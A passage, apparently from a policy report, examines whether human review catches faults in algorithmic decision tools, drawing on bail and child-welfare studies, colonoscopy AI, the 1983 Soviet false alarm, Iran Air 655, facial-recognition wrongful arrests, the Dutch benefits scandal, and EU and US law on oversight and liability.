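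The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Some differed from the displayed scores because records changed after the call, for example when someone identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. An investigation may lead to such changes, so some reports may look underestimated because workers investigated them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores less than the false zeros did. The study is retrospective, so it cannot show which of the workers' advantages mattered most.

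A later study of the same tool, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), found that workers' decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and white children's investigation rates than the tool would have produced alone. This is further evidence that workers used independent judgment, though people had long discussed racial disparities in such tools.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Discretion helped in Allegheny partly because some scores were wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures the effect of discretion when an algorithm is working normally. It examines 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judge could overrule it for any reason. Judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54%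 of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because they are more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss a court date or get arrested again. If the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have produced only 14 such failures, the judge's choices caused two extra failures. Nobody knows how the defendants in jail would have behaved, but the court assigns cases to judges nearly at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

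On average, judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. Results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent offences, so the judges do not seem to have accepted more minor failures to prevent serious ones.

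The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and in similar cases, but they used different information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

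The difference from Allegheny is probably partly due to how much information each decision-maker could get. Bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually asked the defendant nothing. Allegheny's call workers had heard from the person who reported the case and could search the county's records.

The two results are also compatible, because the bail study measures only how much letting people overrule a machine worsens everyday decisions. It does not show how many of the 62 judges would have noticed if the algorithm had begun to read every criminal record as blank. A court that let only the most accurate judges overrule the algorithm might improve ordinary decisions, but fewer people would then be able to stop such a fault.

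Recommendations also affect judges apart from the information they carry. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail decisions in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision, perhaps because the judge can point to it if the decision goes wrong. Public pressure has a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct changed little, so the added accountability did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate.

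In June 2017, the risk tool used by American immigration officers stopped recommending that anyone be released. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers overruled its detention recommendations only slightly more often afterwards, and that supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. The government had changed the tool on purpose, so officers may have read the new recommendations as an instruction. Still, having both officers and supervisors make decisions did little to preserve the earlier standard.

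### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked in four Polish clinics for the kind of skill loss that Bainbridge predicted. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not on others, at random. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without it.

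Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

The main objection to this before-and-after comparison is that it had no group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

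It is also uncertain how much the fall matters to patients. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062) and slightly more cancers, though there were too few cancers to compare. So the adenomas they no longer found were probably the less dangerous ones.

Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change of habit is more plausible. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the study, cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was helping, as though they were waiting for its marks. In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effect of calculators and autopilots. They consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend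 regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

Budzyń's team replied that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials need to establish whether the effect is real. Some evidence suggests the opposite effect. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal that doctors can learn from working with AI.

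If using AI makes doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy, part of the benefit measured in trials may come from that decline. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points compared with unaided colonoscopy. Where the same doctors worked in both groups, getting used to the AI may already have made their unaided results worse. If that had lowered unaided detection by six points in every trial, the gain over doctors who had never used AI would be only about two points.

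### Looking for unknown failures in ordinary use

Researchers could study the Allegheny fault because the county had kept the scores that workers saw and could recalculate what they should have been. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such faults are not uncommon but that organisations rarely disclose them. Any office could run the same check routinely. For example, a benefits office might recalculate a sample of last week's risk scores from fresh records and investigate if many had changed. The office would not have to guess the type of fault in advance. The check would miss any mistake in the model itself, because the second calculation would repeat it.

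Cases that the machine does not flag are harder to check. MASAI could count missed cancers among women with low scores because cancer eventually causes symptoms and a registry records the diagnosis. Outcome records are less complete elsewhere. A defendant in jail cannot show that release would have been safe, and a child whose report nobody investigated may not come to the county's attention again. Without random audits, such systems may have a low rate of known failures only because nobody checked for them.

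A comparison group can reveal harm from causes nobody has listed, if the harm affects a measured outcome. The Polish clinics' random days without AI are an easy way to create one, and a benefits office could switch off its risk scores on random days too. But officials used to the scores may work differently on those days, so the office would also need to compare itself with offices that have never had the software, as TRICORDER did with GP practices. If every office adopts the software at once, only the before-and-after comparison remains, and a change in the law or in who claims benefits could then hide a fault or be mistaken for one.

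## Case reports of systems that informed while people decided

The four cases below come from official inquiries, lawsuits, interviews and journalism. In each, a machine supplied information and a person had the authority to decide. The cases differ in what the person could see, whether anyone had foreseen the failure, and whether a person with authority stopped it.

### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

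Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, had to judge whether the warning was real. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

The satellites looked for the infrared light of a missile's exhaust. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that sunlight set off the alarm. The designers knew that reflected sunlight could be a problem, so they had the satellites watch American missile fields at a grazing angle, where the atmosphere would absorb more of it. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and high clouds over a missile base in Montana could line up so that the clouds reflected enough sunlight to look like a launch.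 The designers had not foreseen that their solution could fail this way, so the case is a good example of an unknown failure mode. It was also a confident error, since the system gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

Petrov had little independent evidence to check the satellite warning against. The policy institute Chatham House, whose account relies mainly on his published interviews, says that readings from other satellites in the same system matched the warning, which made the error look more credible. Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that radar operators had seen no missiles. This was weak evidence in the first few minutes, because ground radars would detect a missile perhaps 15 minutes later than the satellites, so their screens would have been empty even in a real attack.

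His knowledge of war and of the system was more useful. He expected a real attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also knew the satellites had gone into service in a hurry, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The perfect reliability rating made him more suspicious, because he doubted that a signal could pass all of the system's 28 or 29 checks under those conditions.

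Petrov's decision is the best case for the controlled boundary, but the outcome depended a good deal on luck. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50, and he had instructions to rely on the computer. He was on duty only because he was covering for a sick colleague. He believed that the other officers, who had no civilian education, would all have reported an attack. If he was right, the same boundary would have failed on most other nights, when one of them was on duty.

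If Petrov had reported an attack, war would not necessarily have followed. His superiors would have reported to the general staff, who would have consulted the Soviet leader. Chatham House says the Soviet Union probably planned to launch only once it was under attack. Forden and colleagues add that the warnings may have reached the general staff automatically. Petrov was probably one of several people who could have stopped a launch. This weakens the popular claim that he saved the world, but the case is still evidence for keeping people in charge of the decision.

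The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began to use a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that reflected sunlight could not distort both satellites' measurements at the same time. Later duty officers could compare the two measurements, which is a more dependable safeguard than one officer's doubts.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft and displayed data about them, but people decided what each aircraft was and whether to fire.

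The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the system's data tapes, which showed the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending, and others believed him. On this account, the crew replaced the system's correct reading with a wrong one.

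The false identification came first. An operator pointed a separate transponder reader at the aircraft as it left an airport that military and civilian planes shared. The reader did not follow a moving target automatically, and the operator left it pointing near the airport for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The crew associated that code with F-14s, and the operator reported a possible F-14. Aegis never recorded that code for the airliner.

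The altitude error then spread because few people checked it. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on an air-defence officer. That officer relied on the crew member's increasingly loud reports, although a readout directly in front of him showed the aircraft was climbing. Medical advisers to the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are already sure of a situation unconsciously make new data fit it. The investigators also considered a simpler explanation, that the crew member had confused the aircraft's range with its altitude.

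The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment to the floor. One officer said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge the report, but the identification did not change. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, crew members thought the aircraft was a flight for Muslim pilgrims, and their captain judged it no threat to his ship. He was not in the gun battle, so his decision was easier, but it shows that people with similar data could reach the right answer.

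Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a correct altitude reading would probably not have changed the decision, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and was low enough to attack. The head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. Because the armed forces were judging their own people, their criticism of the crew is more persuasive than their finding that nobody was culpable.

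Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives a later explanation that puts more of the blame on the system. It says Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American jet. When the captain asked about 4474, someone answered, correctly for the jet, that it was descending at 450 knots. The source is weak, and the official inquiry did not reach this conclusion. But the inquiry's timeline shows 4474 attached to an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots, about two minutes before the ship fired its missiles. One operator also remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, but its actual speed was about 380. If the explanation is right, Aegis tracked both aircraft correctly but misled the crew by reusing a number they were relying on, a problem that testing the radar's accuracy would not have revealed.

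### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police use facial recognition to search a database for people who resemble an image of a suspect. Under a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, a match "merely serves as an investigative lead" and does not by itself justify an arrest. Many American police forces have similar rules, so on paper a person must find other evidence and decide whether to make an arrest.

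A match is weak evidence because a large database contains many lookalikes. Suppose, for illustration, that one stranger in a million looks enough like the suspect to produce a high score. A search of 30 million people would then return about 30 innocent people. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone the search returns is innocent. A score of 93% measures how alike two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person.

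Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, list 14 people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested because of false facial recognition matches. Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of those arrested. By June 2026 the count was at least 15, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

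That month Robert Dillon, who is on the list, sued over his arrest for trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He lived 300 miles away. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports his claim that an officer photographed the security video with a phone and another agency ran those grainy pictures through the software. The software returned Dillon as a 93% match.

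Police had evidence of the mistake and about eight months between the match and the arrest to correct it. A search of licence-plate readers found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area, and the restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that Dillon also told an officer about a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out the plate search, the poor image and his denial. If so, the judge who was supposed to check the officer's work never saw these reasons for doubt. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Dillon's lawyer showed that he had been at work.

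A restaurant employee had picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup, but this may not have been independent confirmation of the software's match. The software selects someone who resembles the culprit, and police then show a witness that person among others who resemble the culprit less. The witness may choose the same innocent person for the same reason the software did. Yu and Wessler say that tainted lineups contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests. Under a legal settlement, Detroit's police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup.

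Police can also be unaware that a match came from facial recognition. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail, a bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. They could hardly apply a rule about facial recognition without knowing that anyone had used it.

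The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes another case, in which police wrongly arrested Nick after an impersonator took his photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a child. Facial recognition correctly linked the pictures to Nick, so a more accurate algorithm would have made no difference. Police, a judge and prosecutors all failed to establish whether the man in the pictures had sent the messages.

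The latest important ruling came in November 2026, when a federal judge in Kentucky let a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's department had a policy against treating a match as sufficient. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective told the court he had found Osorio's photograph with "investigative tools", without mentioning facial recognition. These are still allegations, because the judge had to assume at this stage that Osorio's account was true.

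A case in Reno, Nevada, where police had no written policy on facial recognition, ended similarly. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a casino's system matched Jason Killinger to a man it had banned. Killinger showed a valid driving licence in his own name, but the officer arrested him and suggested that someone at the motor vehicle department might be conspiring with him. Like the crew member on the Vincennes, the officer seems to have made the contrary evidence fit what he already believed. He later testified that a match needed corroboration and that he had none.

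Police policies include warnings about false matches, so most of these arrests are weak evidence about unforeseen faults. They are better evidence that a written boundary can fail to prevent even an error its writers anticipated.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Officials then reviewed high-scoring applications by hand. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that the model's factors included whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship.

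Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that reviewers did not learn why the model had given an applicant a high score. An official who saw that citizenship had raised the score might have questioned it, but one who saw only the high score would have had to look for a problem without knowing what it was supposed to be. British officials who review benefit advances do not know that a model picked the case, whereas the Dutch reviewers apparently knew that a case was suspicious and so had a reason for distrust that they could not examine.

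Explanations might not have been enough, because a reviewer sees one file at a time and the discrimination lay in which files the model selected. Suppose 10,000 citizens and 10,000 non-citizens apply, and 5% of the applications in each group contain errors. If officials review 1,000 applications from citizens and 3,000 from non-citizens, they will find about 50 errors in the first group and 150 in the second. Every review could be accurate, yet non-citizens would face three times as many investigations. A model that learned from the number of errors found, without adjusting for the number of reviews, would then rate non-citizens as even riskier. Amnesty International describes a similar loop, in which a self-learning model kept flagging non-Dutch applicants more often.

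Being selected by the model could itself harm parents. The digital-rights network EDRi says officials investigated the parents the model selected and suspended their benefits, and that heavy fines could follow (EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*). EDRi also says the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. That figure covers the whole scandal and does not measure the model's errors, because the accusations also reflected how officials treated families once they were under suspicion.

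This was a known failure mode. The authorities chose to use citizenship as a risk factor, and anyone who examined the model could have predicted that it would affect non-citizens more. Human review did not stop the harm, partly because the people with access to individual files could not see the overall pattern.

### Conditions that let people catch a fault

Three conditions seem important for catching a fault: information that does not come from the machine, time to use it, and freedom to disagree.

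| Case | Independent information | Time | Freedom to disagree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm | Knowledge of the system and of how a war might start | Minutes | Limited by instructions | Officer rejected the false warning |
| Iran Air 655 | Visual check impossible, but correct altitude on nearby readouts | Under four minutes, during a battle | Captain could hold fire | Crew shot down the airliner |
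| Facial-recognition arrests | Alibis, travel records and visible differences | Often weeks or months | Policy usually required further evidence | Police arrested innocent people |
| Dutch benefits | No reason given for the high score | Unclear | Unclear | Officials falsely accused parents |

Independent information matters most in the alarm case, which fits the theoretical argument that a person adds protection only to the extent that their errors differ from the machine's. It also helped the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who could still open correct records when their tool displayed wrong scores. But the police had more independent information than Petrov did, and far more time, and often used neither. This suggests that information and time may allow people to catch a fault without ensuring that they look for one.

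Petrov and the police also had different reasons to check what the system told them. He thought of the warning as something to verify, whereas some officers seem to have stopped looking for a suspect once they had a match. A false report of an attack could have been disastrous for Petrov's own country, while a wrongful arrest mainly harms the person arrested. This comparison is speculative, but it suggests that a benefits office should worry more about careless refusals than about careless payments.

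People also need time free from other tasks to check the machine's answer. The captain of the Vincennes and Petrov both had only minutes, but the captain was also fighting a battle. For decisions that can wait, an office could require one piece of evidence from neither the machine nor anyone who had seen its answer. A lineup built around a match would not count, nor would a wage discrepancy that an official had only read from the screen. A phone call to the employer would count if the official asked for the wage without first giving the software's figure.

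### Why cases cannot give rates

Nobody can use a list of 15 wrongful arrests to calculate how often facial recognition leads to them. The AI Incident Database cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation which found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after software connected them to a crime. Many of those people never knew the software had been used, because police seldom disclose it. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of the true total if that total were 1,000, and 0.15% if it were 10,000. The real number of wrongful arrests could also be well above 15. None of these figures would include cases in which a detective dropped a false match after noticing that the person had an alibi.

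Supporters of the boundary most need to count the faults that officials catch, but these leave no public record. Suppose officials in one office catch 95 of every 100 machine faults, and officials in another catch only five. Only the uncaught faults lead to appeals and newspaper stories, so a researcher who studied only the published cases would conclude that human review had failed every time in both offices.

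Famous successes are just as unrepresentative. The 1983 alarm became famous because of what might have happened, and the public did not learn of it until the 1990s. Other officers may have rejected false warnings whose details are still secret, and others may have accepted them before someone higher up noticed the mistake.

Even the facts of a single case can be uncertain. Several crew members on the Vincennes sincerely remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet, but the data tapes showed that it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. No comparable public record exists for the 1983 alarm, so much of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. The accounts of recent arrests rely heavily on lawsuits, which present one side's version, and reports of Osorio's case give different years for his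 arrest.

Case reports are more useful for finding failures to test for than for measuring how often people catch them. A navy can check what happens when its system reuses a track number, and a police force can check whether a match is still labelled with its source after three agencies have passed it on. To measure how often people catch such failures, an organisation would have to record every time someone overruled the machine, find out later whether they were right to, and check whether the machine was right in a random sample of cases where nobody objected.

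## Law, surveys and interviews on who is responsible

The police officer who arrested someone after a false facial-recognition match is usually easy to identify, but it is harder to decide who should answer for the arrest, because another agency and a judge may also have contributed to the mistake. The person who has to answer for a decision may have had no way to prevent the harm, although supporters of the controlled boundary claim that reserving decisions for people makes responsibility clear.

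### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules for particular uses of AI cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rules on human oversight as they stood in July 2026. A provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to detect "unexpected performance", the article's closest reference to unknown failure modes.

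Article 14 mentions automation bias, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial, so awareness is probably a weak protection. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a deployer such as a benefits department also decides how many files each official has to clear in a day, and officials who have no time to open the files can make little use of a provider's override button.

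The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement where it would be disproportionate, so it might not apply to arrests like Robert Dillon's. Two officers comparing the same grainy picture with the same photograph could also make the same mistake.

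None of these duties applies yet. Legislators postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explaining that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules will cover a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A benefits office that installed a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.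 Nobody will be able to observe for some time whether the article makes responsibility clearer in practice.

### Software that only prepares a decision

A designer might expect lighter rules for software that only retrieves and sorts. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out an exemption, in paragraph 3, for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the decision. It covers a system that does one of the following:

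- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances, health or behaviour.

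In a benefits office, software that turns a scanned payslip into database fields is probably exempt, since the law firm Freshfields lists converting unstructured data into structured data as a narrow procedural task. Software that scores claimants on how likely they are to be ineligible is not exempt, because it profiles them. Software that flags wages differing from the employer's figure is harder to classify. The office could call this preparation, but a flag that leads officials to doubt a claim may materially influence the outcome.

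The draft guidelines, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), say a provider cannot exempt a system from the rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The kind of human involvement can still help show that a task is only preparatory. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

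This approach fits the icing experiment, in which wrong status displays did harm without recommending anything. Its weakness is that providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, though they must document why. Whether a flag influences decisions depends on how officials use it, which a provider may not know when it sells the software. Officials could also start treating a summary as a verification, as in Hill's example, even if the software stays the same.

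It can also be unclear which organisation has the duties. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* describes a July 2026 letter from sixteen institutions that administer arbitration, the private settlement of disputes. The institutions warned that the draft guidelines could regulate the wrong actors and obscure who is accountable, because one body administers a case and a separate tribunal decides it. They have an interest in avoiding the duties, but the difficulty is real. Work is similarly divided when a benefits department chooses the software and sets the procedures, while an official signs the decision.

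### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law, already covers some of these decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

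The word "solely" seems to exclude any system in which a person decides. The German credit agency Schufa made a similar argument. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa. When the applicant asked how Schufa had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in outline and said that it merely informed lenders, who made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges wanted to avoid the gap in protection that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would then have to seek an explanation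 from the bank, which did not know how the credit agency, Schufa, had produced the score.

The ruling means that calling a system "advisory" does not settle who made the decision. It assigns duties to the company that understands the score, which seems right. But it also complicates the claim that a boundary makes responsibility clear, because the bank must answer for refusing the loan and Schufa may also have to answer for a decision it denied making.

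The court did not set a percentage for "strongly", and how often officials agree with the software is a poor measure of it. Suppose officials refuse 95 of every 100 claims that software flags. They may be copying the flag, or they may have investigated each claim and found that 95 were ineligible. The office could test this by giving officials comparable flagged claims with the flag hidden. If they still refused 93%, the flag would have little effect on the decision, but if they refused only 60%, they would be drawing strongly on it. This test would be useful to safety teams as well as lawyers because it measures how independent the human check is.

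The ruling is harder to apply to triage. DWP's staff never see the risk rating, so they cannot draw on it, but it still helps determine which requests for advances they examine. The ruling also does not bind British courts. But under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so a signature alone would probably not be enough there either.

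### California's rule on medical denials

Some American statutes set a controlled boundary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may make that determination, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law does not impose the same ban on approvals, so it treats refusals much as the benefits office does.

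The requirement to consider the patient's circumstances is at least as important as the requirement for a clinician. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims picked out by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped to pay doctors faster. If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors had considered almost none of the denials for which they were formally responsible.

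SB 1120 should rule out that practice, but it sets no minimum review time. A regulator would need records of which documents a clinician opened and for how long, or would have to infer from the number of denials that nobody could have read the files.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about its behaviour and had enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways its manufacturer could not predict and its operator cannot control. According to Matthias, it would then be unfair to hold either responsible, and the machine itself cannot be responsible.

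One objection is that the company chose to use a machine it could not predict, and can answer for that choice. This is convincing if the company knew the risk was serious, but a company can know that something may go wrong without being able to foresee a particular failure. The law can also make a company pay without finding anyone at fault. The EU's new product liability rules, for products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for certain harms from defects, such as injury. They do not generally cover financial loss, which is the main harm from a wrongly refused benefit.

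A controlled boundary puts a person between the machine and the decision, but this closes Matthias's responsibility gap only if that person has the knowledge and control that he requires for fair blame. An official who cannot tell why software flagged a claim, and has no time to find out, does not meet those conditions.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard for this called meaningful human control. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) summarises its two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to people's moral reasons. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding by at least one person who designed it or interacts with it. The standard is less demanding than a controlled boundary in that a person need not approve every decision,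 but more demanding in that approval is not enough to meet it. For example, if software prepares refusals because a wage feed has failed, it responds to no reason that anyone at the benefits office would accept, so the refusals fail the tracking condition even if an official signs them.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, warned in 2019 that a person who supervises a machine may become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

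In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. American accident investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for failing to guard against inattention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

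The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. But Uber had given one person the job of watching for rare failures, and Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that people cannot do this for long. The driver was responsible for looking away, but Uber was also responsible because it relied so heavily on a driver's attention.

Supporters can reply that these problems come from badly designed roles, and that naming the person in charge helps if that person also has information, time and power. Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group whose definition of control is similar, requiring that people can make informed choices early enough to influence the system. The reply is persuasive, but it narrows the claim, since the boundary then makes responsibility clear only in organisations that provide those conditions. McClune (2026), in *Under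 the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, doubts that many do. In her view, nobody says exactly who the overseer is, and the person who overrides a system is penalised for it.

### Whom people blame

Mock-juror experiments suggest what that penalty might be for a radiologist. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and the patient had suffered harm. They varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

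| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The share of participants who sided with the patient rose by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI. The share fell slightly when the radiologist agreed with a wrong AI, but these reductions could be due to chance. Participants who also learned how often the AI made mistakes tended to judge the radiologist less harshly.

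Some of the extra blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who receives a warning has more reason to look again. But jurors hear only about cases that ended badly, not about the many times a radiologist correctly dismissed a false alarm. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit therefore has an incentive to accept the AI's warnings even when they look wrong, which would weaken the independent judgment the boundary relies on.

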